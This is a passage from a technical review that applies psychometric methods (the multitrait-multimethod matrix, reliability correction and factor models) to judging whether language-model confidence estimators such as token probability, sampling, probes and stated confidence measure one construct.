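Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, turned these ideas into a procedure. They treat every test as the combination of a *trait*, which the test is meant to measure, and a method. Scores vary with both, and the variation due to the method is *method variance*. If a study has only one trait, a high correlation between two tests could come from the trait or from something their methods share. Separating these explanations takes at least two traits, each measured by at least two methods.

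One of their examples concerns attitudes towards fathers and bosses. When both attitudes came from an interview, they correlated at 0.64, which looks like evidence of a general attitude to authority. When one came from the interview and the other from a checklist, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.08. The two measures of attitude towards the boss correlated at −0.10.

The matrix below applies the procedure to confidence, with invented numbers. A researcher puts 1,000 questions to one model and measures two traits for each question: the chance that the model's answer is right, and how ambiguous the question is. To keep the correlations positive, the researcher scores ambiguity in reverse, as clarity. The three methods are:

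- **Probe.** One probe learns from labels that say whether the answer was right, and another from labels that say whether the question was ambiguous.
- **Token probability.** The researcher reads P(True) for the answer, and then the probability of "no" in reply to the question "Does this have more than one reading?"
- **Sampling.** The scores are the majority share among ten sampled answers and the majority share among ten sampled restatements of the question.

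P(True) is a better choice here than sequence probability, which agrees with the sample share by construction.

| | Probe: right | Probe: clear | Token: right | Token: clear | Sampling: right | Sampling: clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe: right | (0.90) | | | | | |
| Probe: clear | 0.30 | (0.88) | | | | |
| Token: right | **0.58** | 0.22 | (0.85) | | | |
| Token: clear | 0.20 | **0.55** | 0.35 | (0.80) | | |
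| Sampling: right | **0.55** | 0.24 | **0.60** | 0.27 | (0.80) | |
| Sampling: clear | 0.25 | **0.50** | 0.28 | **0.52** | 0.65 | (0.75) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, the correlations between two runs of the same measurement. The bold numbers are correlations between measures of the same trait by different methods. Campbell and Fiske set four criteria:

1. The bold correlations should be significantly above zero and large enough to encourage further work. This is convergent validity. Here they run from 0.50 to 0.60, so the matrix passes.
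2. Each bold correlation should be higher than the correlations of the same two measures with a different trait measured by a different method. The highest of those is 0.28, so the matrix passes again. This may seem too obvious to state, but published tests often failed it.
3. Each bold correlation should also be higher than the correlations of the same two measures with a different trait measured by the *same* method. The probe (0.30) and token probability (0.35) pass. Sampling fails, because its two scores correlate at 0.65.
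4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whichever methods the researcher uses. Two traits have only one correlation for each pairing of methods, so there is no pattern to compare. Testing this would take a third trait, such as the length of the answer.

The last three concern discriminant validity, since a measure that correlates with everything isn't a measure of anything in particular.

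Sampling's failure means that a low majority share among the answers predicts how far the restatements will agree better than it predicts the probe or P(True) score for the same answer. Something in the sampling procedure must affect both sampling scores, possibly the program that groups texts by meaning. If that program is too strict about dates, questions about dates will get low scores on both traits, however sure the model is and however clear the question. The correlation between the two traits is 0.24 to 0.28 when only one of them is measured by sampling, so using sampling for both seems to add nearly 0.4 to the correlation.

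The majority share still correlates at 0.55 and 0.60 with the other measures of whether the answer is right, so it has some value. But when it differs from them on a question, the sampling procedure is a plausible cause. Campbell and Fiske thought that most measures of individual differences would fail the third criterion, and in their own illustrative matrix only one of three methods meets it.

Estimators could also fail the first criterion, if measures of the same trait barely correlate. Perhaps neither method measures the trait, or one of them measures something else. The trait may also not be a single thing, and each method may pick up a different tendency. In that case, a language model would have no confidence independent of how it is measured. The rest of the matrix can help to decide between these explanations. For instance, if one of the estimators correlates with measures of ambiguity,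 it may be measuring ambiguity instead of confidence.

Even passing all four criteria distinguishes a trait only from the other traits in the matrix. An estimator that clearly measures something other than ambiguity could still be measuring how difficult the question looks, if the matrix didn't include difficulty.

### Correcting for unreliability

Correlations can also be low because the measurements are noisy. Suppose that every score is a true value plus a random error, and that the errors of two estimators are unrelated to each other and to the true values. The noise then shrinks the correlation by a known factor, and dividing by that factor undoes it:

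$$r_{\text{true}}=\frac{r_{xy}}{\sqrt{r_{xx}\,r_{yy}}}$$

Here $r_{xy}$ is the observed correlation, and $r_{xx}$ and $r_{yy}$ are the two reliabilities. If stated confidence and the majority share correlate at 0.42 and have reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.7, the corrected value is $0.42/\sqrt{0.42}$, or about 0.65. With measurements this noisy, even a perfect relationship would produce an observed correlation of only about 0.65.

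In the invented matrix, the correction raises sampling's 0.65 to 0.84 and its four same-trait correlations to between 0.62 and 0.73. Since 0.84 is higher than all four, noise doesn't explain why sampling failed.

*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) applied the correction to models' descriptions of their own behaviour. The correlation between self-described verbosity and human ratings of the same models rose from 0.40 to 0.71 after correction, although with 25 models the uncorrected figure was not clearly above zero. For the four other traits, the corrected correlations were between −0.18 and 0.26, so noise could not explain the weak agreement on those traits.

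The corrected correlation is only as accurate as the reliability estimates used to compute it. With reliabilities of 0.3 and 0.4, the same observed correlation of 0.42 would become 1.21, which is above the maximum possible value of 1. If both estimators use the same ten samples, their errors are positively correlated and the corrected value is too high. Estimating reliability by rerunning an unchanged prompt misses any variation that comes from its wording. The formula is for Pearson correlations, so it is an approximation for the rank correlations common in this field.

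### The one-factor model

The idea that several estimators measure one thing has a simple mathematical form. Let $x_i$ be the score that estimator $i$ gives to a question, and let $f$ be a latent variable, the unobserved quantity that all the estimators are supposed to reflect. The one-factor model is

$$x_i=\lambda_i f+e_i$$

where $\lambda_i$ is the estimator's *loading* and $e_i$ is everything that affects this estimator alone. If all the scores and $f$ have a variance of 1, a loading of 0.8 means that the latent variable accounts for 64% of the estimator's variance. Two estimators then correlate only through $f$, so their correlation is the product of their loadings, $r_{ij}=\lambda_i\lambda_j$.

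Suppose that P(True), the majority share and a probe are estimators 1, 2 and 3, with correlations $r_{12}=0.6$, $r_{13}=0.5$ and $r_{23}=0.4$. The first loading follows directly:

$$\lambda_1=\sqrt{\frac{r_{12}\,r_{13}}{r_{23}}}=\sqrt{\frac{0.6\times0.5}{0.4}}\approx0.87$$

The same calculation gives loadings of 0.69 for the majority share and 0.58 for the probe. Multiplying the loadings in pairs returns exactly 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, so software would report a perfect fit. But the model would fit perfectly even if it were false, because it uses three loadings to explain three correlations. That leaves no *degrees of freedom*, meaning no observations left over that could contradict the model.

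For example, P(True) and the majority share might reflect one construct, with loadings of 0.87 and 0.69, while the probe reflects a second, perhaps whether the model can handle this kind of question at all, with a loading of 0.90. If the two constructs correlate at 0.64, the probe's correlation with P(True) is 0.87 × 0.64 × 0.90, or 0.50, and its correlation with the majority share is 0.40. These are the same correlations as before, but the probe would be a good measure of the second construct rather than a mediocre measure of the first.

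Three correlations can sometimes rule out a single factor, even though they can't confirm one. Loadings can't exceed 1, so if all three correlations are positive, none can be smaller than the product of the other two. Contreras applied this bound to models' descriptions of their own responsiveness, which correlated at 0.53 with ratings by other language models but at 0.18 with human ratings. A single factor would require the second correlation to be at least 0.32. With 25 models, the shortfall was too uncertain to reject a single factor.

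A fourth estimator brings the number of correlations to six and the number of loadings to four, so two degrees of freedom remain. One factor now implies

$$r_{12}\,r_{34}=r_{13}\,r_{24}=r_{14}\,r_{23}$$

and real data can violate this. Say the researcher adds a second probe, which reflects the second construct with a loading of 0.80. It correlates at 0.72 with the first probe, but at only 0.44 with P(True) and 0.36 with the majority share. The three products come to 0.43, 0.18 and 0.18, and the one-factor model fails.

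A study needs at least two estimators of each construct it is meant to distinguish. A fourth estimator of the *first* construct would not have exposed the problem, because the probe would still have been the only measure of the second, and one factor would have fitted as well as before. Even with two estimators of each, the two that correlate at 0.72 might do so because both are probes.

### Method factors and general factors

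To represent this possibility, a model can give each method a latent variable of its own. The measurement of trait $t$ by method $m$ is then

$$x_{tm}=\lambda_{tm}T_t+\gamma_{tm}M_m+e_{tm}$$

where $T_t$ is the trait, $M_m$ is the method factor, and $\lambda_{tm}$ and $\gamma_{tm}$ are the loadings on them. Two scores from one method can now correlate because their traits are related, because they share a method, or both. In the invented matrix, the traits explain roughly 0.25 of the correlation of 0.65 between the sampling scores, and the method factor has to supply the other 0.40.

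The most general version lets the traits correlate with one another and the methods with one another. With two traits and three methods, it has 16 unknowns but only 15 correlations, so it can't be estimated from the invented matrix. With three traits and three methods, it has 24 unknowns and 36 correlations.

In a *general-plus-specific* model, every measure instead reflects one general factor, and groups of similar measures also share a specific factor. For confidence estimators, one specific factor might represent what all probes share, and another what all sampling methods share. If an estimator had a loading of 0.7 on the general factor and 0.5 on its specific factor, the general factor would account for 49% of its variance and the specific factor for 25%. If the general factor were that dominant for every estimator, averaging estimators of different kinds would be a sensible way to measure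 it.

The general factor still needs an interpretation. Campbell and Fiske discuss a test of mechanical and electrical knowledge, with some questions in words and others in pictures. A general factor accounted for about 61% of the systematic variance, the form of the questions for about a fifth, and the subject for just over a tenth. The general factor could be practical competence, but it could also be diligence or skill at multiple-choice tests, which would help with every question. Similarly, a general factor among confidence estimators could be the model's confidence or some property of the question that affects all the estimators.

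### Causes and components

All these models assume that the construct causes the scores, as heat causes the readings of several thermometers. Some constructs are instead composed of their indicators. Socioeconomic status, for example, is a combination of income, education and occupation. If a person's income rises, so does their status, but their education needn't change. The indicators of a composite needn't correlate, and leaving one out changes what the composite means.

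A score that combines several estimators can detect errors better than each estimator alone because the estimators carry different information. Its success is therefore not evidence that they measure one underlying quantity.

Experiments are the best way to tell whether the estimates share a cause. Cronbach and Meehl recommend changing the trait deliberately and checking whether the test score follows. If one state of the model causes all the estimates, giving the model a document that contains the answer should raise P(True), the majority share and the probe's output together. There is no reason to expect this if confidence is just a name for the average of the estimates.

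### Across questions or across models

The correlation between two estimators also depends on whether it is computed across questions or across models. Within a single model, two estimators correlate *across questions* if answers that score low on one tend to score low on the other. A researcher could instead average each estimator over all questions for each model and correlate the averages *across models*. Suppose three models have average token probabilities of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and average stated confidences of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90. The correlation across models is 1, even if stated confidence is unrelated to token probability within each model. An honesty evaluation is usually meant to determine whether a model doubted a particular answer, so the correlation across questions is the relevant one.

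Comparisons across models are also difficult because larger models tend to do better on everything, so scores can correlate even when they measure different abilities. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) examines this problem for benchmarks, the standard question sets researchers use to measure models' abilities. If several mathematics benchmarks measure one ability, their scores should correlate with one another, and more strongly than with scores on history trivia. Kearns reviews an analysis by Ilić and Gignac of 591 models, in which a single factor explained 66% of the variance in benchmark scores. This factor resembles the general factor in human intelligence, but a model's parameter count, which has no human counterpart, predicted a quarter of the factor's variation.

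Kearns therefore proposes a statistical model in which a language model's size influences its abilities, and its abilities influence its scores with some measurement error. On data from a public leaderboard, this approach removed the dominant factor. It also predicted scores on unseen benchmarks better than a method that leaves out measurement error. For studies of confidence, the simplest precaution is to analyse each language model separately, so that size is constant.

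### The extended framework

Psychologists have found the 1959 criteria easy to understand but hard to apply rigorously. The criteria use observed correlations, which mix real relationships with noise, and they come without significance tests. Factor models were meant to solve these problems, but the general model with correlated traits and methods often yields no solution, or an impossible one with negative variances, even on data simulated to fit it. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise between the criteria and these models.

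They measure every combination of trait and method with several indicators, preferably three or more. A first model estimates a latent variable for each combination, which removes much of the noise, and the matrix then holds the correlations between these latent variables. This model is simpler and rarely fails to produce a solution. Each of the old criteria becomes a difference between average correlations, with a standard error, so a researcher can test whether the same-trait correlations are higher. They also split the fourth criterion in two, adding a check that correlations between traits have a similar average size under every method.

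Their demonstration uses questionnaires and test scores from 18,047 pupils in four countries. It covers five traits, such as self-concept (how good pupils think they are at a subject), in mathematics and four sciences. School subjects take the place of methods. Measures of the same trait in two subjects had an average correlation of 0.43. This was 0.28 higher than for different traits in different subjects, but only 0.04 higher than for different traits in the same subject. For mathematics, the second difference was zero.

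Marsh and colleagues also treat traits and methods symmetrically, because which of them counts as a nuisance depends on the question. In the pupils' data, self-concept in mathematics correlated at 0.51 with self-concept in physics and at 0.35 with extrinsic motivation in mathematics. The difference of 0.16 is evidence for self-concept as one trait across subjects and against a single attitude to mathematics. The correlation of 0.65 for sampling in the invented matrix could likewise be a finding about the model, if the spread of its outputs is a trait of interest rather than an artefact of how a program groups texts.

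Most factor models also assume that the separate effects of traits and methods add up. That assumption failed in the pupils' data, where some traits held together better in some subjects than in others. Something similar is likely for language models. For example, sampling might measure confidence on trivia well but measure ambiguity badly.

Applying the framework to one language model would require at least two traits and two methods, and preferably three of each. Each method could have three indicators, such as three wordings of P(True), three separate batches of samples, or three probes trained on different questions. With three traits and three methods, that makes 27 scores per question. This takes a lot of computation, but a model can answer thousands of questions, which few human volunteers could do.

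### What researchers have tried with language models

Most applications so far concern personality or ability. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) reports that factor models derived from human data poorly fit language models' answers to personality questionnaires.

Contreras avoided this problem by deriving the traits from the models' own answers. Each of 25 models answered 300 items thirty times, and their answers yielded five highly reliable traits. Human raters and a panel of language models then judged samples of the models' behaviour on the same traits. The two kinds of judge agreed at 0.51 on average, but the models' self-descriptions correlated with the human ratings at only 0.09. Models can therefore give very consistent self-descriptions that don't match how they behave.

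In *Coordinates of Capability*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) arrange nine existing measures of model behaviour in a grid of traits and methods. But each method in the grid measures only one trait. Paraphrasing a prompt, for example, measures instability, and asking for both sides of a dispute measures breadth of viewpoint. The grid therefore can't separate traits from methods in the way Campbell and Fiske intended.

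Work on confidence has used parts of the approach. Ghosh and colleagues measured confidence by three methods in the same models, which tests convergence, but they did not measure a second trait. Campbell and Fiske complained in 1959 that most studies in the literature used only part of the approach.

Cacioli (2026), in *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3–9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs*, first tested whether a confidence score varies enough to separate right answers from wrong ones, a more basic question than what the score measures. Numerical stated confidence failed this test in all seven small models, mostly because the models gave ratings at or near the top of the scale. Scores that hardly vary can't correlate strongly with anything, so a low correlation with another estimator would reveal little about the construct.

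*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* (2026) compares two ways of eliciting confidence in 20 models. Three versions of Gemma 3, a family of open-weight models, passed a validity check when they could keep or withdraw an answer and bet on it. On a different set of questions, the confidence they stated as a number had AUROCs of 0.498, 0.505 and 0.565, where 0.5 is chance. Both the format and the questions changed between the tests, so we can't tell which caused the different results. A full matrix would use the same questions for every method.

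*Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations* (2026) includes a test of discriminant validity. The test is whether "warrant", the strength and scope of the support for a model's recommendation, helps predict how much people agree once the model's stated confidence is known. This could distinguish warrant from stated confidence, but not from confidence measured in some other way.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to measure confidence and a second trait, each by several methods, in the same language model. *Why Don't You Know?* provides some of the materials for a study with ambiguity as the second trait, because it ran its confidence estimators on clear and vague versions of the same questions. A researcher would still have to measure ambiguity with the same methods.

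## How stable is each estimator on its own?

Two noisy measures of the same construct correlate weakly, which is why psychologists correct correlations for unreliability. Disagreement between stated confidence and token probability is therefore evidence against a single construct only if each measure gives similar results when repeated.

*A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) distinguishes test-retest reliability, which researchers measure by repeating the same prompt with the same settings, from parallel-forms reliability, which they measure by rewording the prompt without changing its meaning. The retest is necessary even at temperature 0 because rounding errors and unannounced updates to a model can change its output.

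*The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* includes one such retest, in which GLM-5 answered the same 598 multiple-choice questions twice, three months apart, with the same prompt at temperature 0. On 98.5% of the questions, GLM-5 was either right both times or wrong both times, but its stated confidences in the two runs correlated at only 0.71. With that reliability, even a noise-free measure of the same construct would correlate with GLM-5's stated confidence at no more than about 0.84.

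### Token probability and the text before the answer

To read the probability of "Canberra", a researcher has to choose the text before it. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, tested how much this choice matters. They used five open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, two of them released since late 2025, and four question-answering datasets. Each of the 20 model-dataset pairs had 734 to 1,155 questions.

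Kim and Kang asked each model for its best guess and the probability that the guess was correct, so one reply supplied both the answer and the stated confidence. They then kept the answer, the stated confidence and the correctness label fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when they measured its length-normalised probability.

| Text before the answer | Average token probability | AUROC of token probability | AUROC of stated confidence |
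|---|---|---|---|
| The bare question | 0.149 | 0.568 | 0.702 |
| The question and a request for a short guess | 0.562 | 0.722 | 0.702 |
| The original prompt, which asks for a guess and its probability | 0.732 | 0.757 | 0.702 |

Stated confidence discriminates better than token probability after the bare question but worse after the original prompt. Switching between these two contexts changed the AUROC gap between the estimators by 0.189 on average, which is more than the gap's average size after the bare question (0.145). The ECE gap changed by 0.287, compared with a size of 0.304 after the bare question. On each metric, the better estimator changed in 8 of the 20 settings, counting only cases where the 95% intervals excluded a tie in both contexts.

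Token probability had a higher AUROC after the original prompt than after the bare question in all 20 settings, so the context affected which answers looked more certain, not just the level of the scores. ECE rose in some settings and fell in others. Token probabilities were low after the bare question and high after the original prompt, so the bare question gave better calibration where a model was mostly wrong, and the original prompt usually did where it was mostly right. The average ECE was almost the same in both contexts (0.309 and 0.308) because large changes in individual settings cancelled out.

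Most of the shift came from the instruction to answer briefly. Between the request for a short guess and the original prompt, the gap moved by only 0.050 in AUROC and 0.113 in ECE, with no clear reversals. A chat model probably often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so the low probability of a one-word answer would partly reflect the model's style. The multiple-choice results fit this explanation, since both prompts asked for a single letter and the AUROC gap moved by 0.043 on average, with no reversals. Token probability therefore seems much more stable across prompts that request the same form of answer than the headline figures suggest.

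Measuring an answer's probability after the prompt that produced it also favors that answer. Kim and Kang compared two answers that a model had given to the same question under different prompts. After the bare question, the answers' probabilities differed by 0.008 on average. After the prompt that had produced one of them, that answer scored 0.187 higher. This is partly because the model had chosen its most likely token at every step under that prompt.

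The shift was at least as large in four bigger models, with up to 72 billion parameters. It was smaller in base models, which haven't been trained to follow instructions, and its direction under AUROC was mixed. Kim and Kang also tested whether recalibrating token probabilities in one context works in the other. In all 20 settings, the transferred correction gave a worse Brier score than one fitted in the context where it was applied.

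### Rewording the prompt and the answer

Xia and colleagues studied wording across ten estimators and eleven models, including GPT-4o and open-weight models of 7 to 123 billion parameters. They measured three properties:

- *Robustness* is high if confidence stays the same when the instruction changes but the answer doesn't. They used ten wordings, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question".
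- *Stability* is high if sampled answers with the same meaning get the same confidence.
- *Sensitivity* is high if answers with different meanings get different confidences.

Robustness is 1 minus the standard deviation of the confidence across wordings, computed for each question and averaged over questions. Stability uses the same formula across equivalent answers. The table shows results on a dataset of science questions, averaged over models.

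| Estimator | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.68 |
| Token probability, recalibrated | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| P(True) | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| Probe on the answer's last token | 0.89 | 0.92 | 0.21 | 0.75 |
| Probe on the question's last token | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.68 |
| Stated confidence | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.64 |

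Most estimators look very stable, but the measure is biased towards scores that hardly vary. Recalibration narrowed the range of the token probabilities without changing their order, and this alone raised robustness from 0.94 to 0.99. The probe on the question's last token has perfect stability because its input does not include the answer.

Reliability in the psychometric sense compares the noise with the differences between questions. Suppose one estimator has a standard deviation of 0.02 across wordings and 0.02 across questions, while another has 0.10 and 0.30. Their robustness scores would be 0.98 and 0.90. But the correlation between two wordings would be 0.50 for the first estimator (0.0004/0.0008) and 0.90 for the second (0.09/0.10). The first would therefore be much less useful for ranking questions, despite its higher robustness score.

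Averages can also hide large changes on single questions. A Mistral model with 123 billion parameters gave the same answer to a question about titanium under all ten wordings, but its stated confidence was 1.00 after five of them and 0.00 after the other five. Xia and colleagues also left out any wording that changed the answer, which removed between 12% and 36% of wordings, depending on the dataset. Models are probably less sure of the questions where this happened, so the published figures may overstate robustness.

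They did not test sampling consistency, because their measures themselves compare several sampled answers.

### Probes

The probe on the answer's last token had the lowest robustness on all four datasets. For example, Llama 70B answered a question about lenses with "Concave lens" in one sample and "Concave" in another, and the probe gave these answers confidences of 0.07 and 1.00, respectively. Xia and colleagues suggest that the final word has too much influence because the probe reads the hidden state there.

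Other studies report different results on how well probes work after rewording. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe for correctness on original answers and tested it on paraphrased answers to unseen questions, where it reached an AUROC of 0.926. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) reworded the questions instead. It found an "honesty direction" in the hidden states of five models fine-tuned on wrong answers. In all five, the direction's AUROC fell from almost 1 on the original questions to between 0.52 and 0.59 on the reworded ones.

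These results aren't directly comparable. *The Confidence Manifold* made its paraphrases from fixed templates, which change the wording only mildly, and the honesty direction comes from specially trained models and doesn't measure confidence. Still, the contrast shows that a near-perfect score on the original wording doesn't guarantee stability.

Retraining a probe can also change it, because training starts from random values set by a number called the seed. *Encoded but Not Decoded* (2026) trained probes for grammatical structure with three seeds. Accuracy stayed between 0.979 and 1.000 for a Qwen3 model with 14 billion parameters, but was 0.604, 0.479 and 0.625 for a small Gemma 4 base model. Even probes with equal accuracy can give different scores to the same question, and comparisons with other estimators depend on those scores.

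### Sampling and clustering

Sampling consistency is unreliable partly because it is estimated from a limited number of samples. Suppose a researcher estimates the probability of a fixed answer from its share of $M$ samples, and the true probability is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. Estimates from two batches would then correlate at $M/(M+2)$, which is 0.71 for five samples and 0.83 for ten. If the true probabilities are instead spread evenly between 0.8 and 1, the correlation is $M/(M+26)$, or only 0.28 for ten samples. The same procedure can therefore be reliable on questions of varied difficulty but unreliable on questions that are all easy for the model.

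Estimates also vary with the settings used to compute them. *Position* (Chen, Da and colleagues, 2026) argues that most uncertainty scores for language models are just unsupervised clustering: they sort outputs into groups without labels to show which group is right. Semantic entropy does this explicitly, and its value depends on the sampling settings, the prompt and the rule for grouping answers. Chen and colleagues base this part of their case mostly on earlier studies, and point out that the method itself provides no way to determine which settings are correct.

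They extend the argument to P(True), on the grounds that hidden states with high and low P(True) form separate clusters. This is less convincing, because the hidden state determines P(True), so some separation is expected. The separation doesn't show that P(True) depends on arbitrary settings in the way that semantic entropy does.

In their own experiment, Chen and colleagues used Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters to compare the tenth of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Semantic entropy and P(True) shared about 15% of these questions, when chance would give 10%. Semantic entropy and a measure based on a graph of similarities between samples shared about 24%, although both use sampled answers. Chen and colleagues interpret this as fundamental disagreement about which questions are uncertain. But unreliable scores would also produce low overlap, and the comparison does not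 include each method's overlap with itself on a fresh set of samples.

Temperature changes how a model behaves, which could be a reason for a score to respond to it. Chen and colleagues argue, however, that a score which works only at particular settings reflects the sampling procedure more than what the model knows. Near temperature 0, for example, all the samples agree and AUROC falls towards 0.5. The paper proposes reporting AUROC over a range of settings, as the area under a "stability curve". This would discourage researchers from reporting only their best setting, but AUROC could stay constant while the score's ranking of the questions changed. Correlating the scores from different settings would test for such changes directly.

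Their broader complaint is that these methods miss errors that a model repeats, which matters more for error detection than for an honesty evaluation.

### Stated confidence

Xia and colleagues found that stated confidence had an average robustness of 0.986 when they reworded the request for an answer, but 0.913 when they reworded the request for confidence. The rewordings of the confidence request included other number scales, "certainty" in place of "confidence", and verbal labels such as "highly likely". Ghosh and colleagues reject treating stated confidence as one stable quantity because their formats agreed so weakly.

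Smaller changes have smaller effects. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek Flash on 99 trivia questions. They fixed each answer and asked for confidence in it again, once with a paraphrase and once by asking for the probability that the answer was wrong. Confidence changed by 0.043 to 0.084 on average, and it crossed a threshold of 0.8 for 4% to 9% of answers. Each model made only eight or nine errors, so the study can't show much about the effect on discrimination.

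A model's confidence in an answer also depends on how the answer is worded. Kim and Kang gave models an answer and asked only for the probability that it was correct. On trivia questions, confidence in the reference answer was 0.114 higher than in another accepted name for the same thing, but only 0.074 higher than in a plausible wrong answer. When the researchers used the alternative name as the right answer, confidence was slightly higher in the wrong answer. Giving a model its own answer back left about 97% of its confidence values unchanged, so supplying the answer had little effect by itself.

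The seven small models that Cacioli tested hardly varied their stated confidence. On 524 trivia questions, an average of 91.7% of their stated confidences were 95 or higher, and two models never gave a value below 50. Cacioli also tried ten verbal categories, but this prompt reduced accuracy to below 5% in five of the models, so the ratings in the two formats were no longer for the same answers.

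### A validity screen from clinical testing

A model that always reports 95% confidence would look perfectly stable in a retest. Clinical psychologists have a similar problem with patients who answer "true" to every item of a personality questionnaire, so they check for such patterns before they interpret the scores. *Screen Before You Interpret* (Cacioli, 2026) adapts this check to language models.

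The simplest version asks a model, after each answer, whether to keep or withdraw it. The screen then calculates three indices, which retain their clinical names:

| Index | Definition | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| L | share of wrong answers that the model keeps | 0.95 or more |
| Fp | share of right answers that the model withdraws | 0.50 or more |
| RBS | Fp minus the share of wrong answers that the model withdraws | above 0 |

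The indices help to distinguish between models that keep every answer, withdraw every answer or choose at random, since all three could produce an AUROC of 0.5. A signal is *Invalid* if an index passes its threshold by a statistically secure margin, and *Indeterminate* if that margin is too uncertain. It is *Valid* if it raises no warning and the whole 95% interval for RBS lies below 0, meaning the model withdraws wrong answers measurably more often than right ones.

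Suppose a model gets 400 questions right and 40 wrong, and keeps 396 of the right answers and 39 of the wrong ones. L, the share of wrong answers kept, is 0.975, which is above the threshold. The verdict is still Indeterminate, because an Invalid verdict on L also requires the lower limit of the 95% interval to be above 0.90, and here it is 0.87. A model that keeps all its wrong answers needs at least 35 of them for an Invalid verdict on L, and a model that keeps 95% of them needs at least 139. Accurate models rarely make that many errors on a few hundred questions.

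The November 2026 version of the screen corrects serious mistakes in the original data. In a free-text part of the test, DeepSeek-R1 declined to answer 71 of 72 questions, and the software recorded these refusals as wrong answers that the model had kept. Automatic grading also marked some right answers wrong. Cacioli has excluded the free-text part and changed several rules. Because Cacioli set the new rules using the same data, the verdicts describe these models but don't validate the screen.

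The corrected analysis covers 20 models and 452 two-option questions. Fifteen models are Valid, four are Indeterminate, and only DeepSeek-R1 is Invalid, because it withdrew 95% of its correct answers. The verdicts aren't very reliable. When Cacioli applied the screen to random halves of the questions, only six of the 20 models received the same verdict at least 90% of the time.

For confidence on a scale from 0 to 100, the researcher has to choose a cut point above which confidence counts as high, and this choice can reverse the verdict. With a cut at 50, 24 of the 33 models in *The Metacognitive Profile Atlas* are Invalid, because almost all their answers count as high. With a cut at 90 or 95, 28 or 29 are Valid. Cacioli recommends fixing one cut point in advance, ideally the threshold that people will use in practice. The "Invalid" verdicts in the study of seven small models come from the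 old rules with a cut at 50, so they show only that 50 is a useless threshold for those models. The AUROCs of 0.527 to 0.683 suggest that the ratings still contain a weak signal.

A Valid verdict doesn't guarantee a useful signal. Gemma 3 12B gets one at a cut of 95, although its AUROC is barely above chance. Results also don't carry over between formats. Across 20 models, how well the decision to keep or withdraw an answer tracked correctness was unrelated to the AUROC of stated confidence on another set of questions ($\rho=-0.07$). DeepSeek-R1 had an AUROC of 0.769 when it stated its confidence as a number.

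The corrections also showed that 980 of the 1,500 confidences recorded for GPT-oss-120B were a default value of 50. The software had inserted this value when it could not find a number in the reply, so those records don't measure the model's confidence.

### What a reliability check should contain

Before comparing estimators, a study could measure each of them several times on the same questions, after removing refusals and default values.

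| Estimator | Repeat the measurement | Vary the details |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Score the same answer again | Use several prompts that request the same form of answer |
| Sampling consistency | Draw a second, independent batch | Change the number of samples and the rule for grouping answers |
| Hidden-state probe | Retrain with new seeds and on different questions | Reword the test questions and answers |
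| Stated confidence | Ask again in a new conversation | Reword the request, and use numbers, verbal labels and bets |

Each row should include the correlation between versions across questions, computed separately for each model, as well as the AUROC of each version. The reliability estimate also has to include the same sources of noise as the comparison between estimators. If a study takes token probability from one prompt and stated confidence from another, variation between prompts is part of that noise.

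Rewording the question itself is a useful test of all four estimators, but a new wording might also change how confident the model is. Running every estimator on both wordings helps to distinguish a change in the model's confidence from an unstable estimator. If all the estimates fall together, the model's confidence has probably changed, but if only the probe's output falls, the probe is the more likely cause.

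## How closely do the estimators agree on the same questions?

To test whether estimators agree, researchers have to apply several of them to the same questions and correlate the scores. The most complete attempt so far is an audit by Ghosh and colleagues, who compared stated confidence, a hidden-state probe and agreement among samples. They registered their hypotheses and pass marks in advance.

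### An audit of three estimators

The audit covers five Qwen2.5 models, four instruction-tuned models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and one base model with 7 billion. Each model answered questions from six tiers. Three tiers test factual recall about popular subjects, obscure subjects and deliberately difficult facts. The other three contain school word problems, easier mathematics problems and harder ones. Each model-tier pair is a *cell* of 500 questions, giving 30 cells and 15,000 answers.

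Stated confidence failed the first registered test, which required a rank correlation of at least 0.60 between each pair of prompt formats. Ghosh and colleagues chose this test because they reasoned that a stable property of the model should not change much with the prompt format.

| Formats compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Number from 0 to 100, and five verbal labels | 0.126 |
| Number from 0 to 100, and the choice to answer or pass | −0.069 |
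| Five verbal labels, and the choice to answer or pass | 0.247 |

Part of the problem is that the number hardly varies, since it was 90 or higher in 13,121 of the 15,000 replies. But the model passed in 26.8% of those cases (about 3,500), even though a model that was 90% sure would gain 0.7 points on average by answering under the audit's scoring rule. Some of these models may be too small to apply the rule. Passing then wouldn't reflect doubt, but the answer-or-pass format would also be a poor measure of confidence. The lack of variation also can't explain the correlation of 0.247, which doesn't involve the number.

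Ghosh and colleagues used the five labels for comparisons with the other estimators. Stated confidence was usable in only 12 of the 30 cells. The base model, for instance, almost always chose "certain" or "no idea".

### Why the same data give correlations of 0.086 and 0.83

Across all the test questions, stated confidence and the probe had a rank correlation of 0.086. Ghosh and colleagues then calibrated both estimators within each cell, and the pooled correlation rose to 0.83. They attribute most of the increase to differences in difficulty between cells.

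Calibration replaces each raw score with the model's accuracy at that score in that cell. If a score barely predicts whether an answer is right, its calibrated values are all close to the cell's overall accuracy. Two such scores would both be low in hard cells and high in easy ones, so they would correlate across cells even if they were unrelated within every cell.

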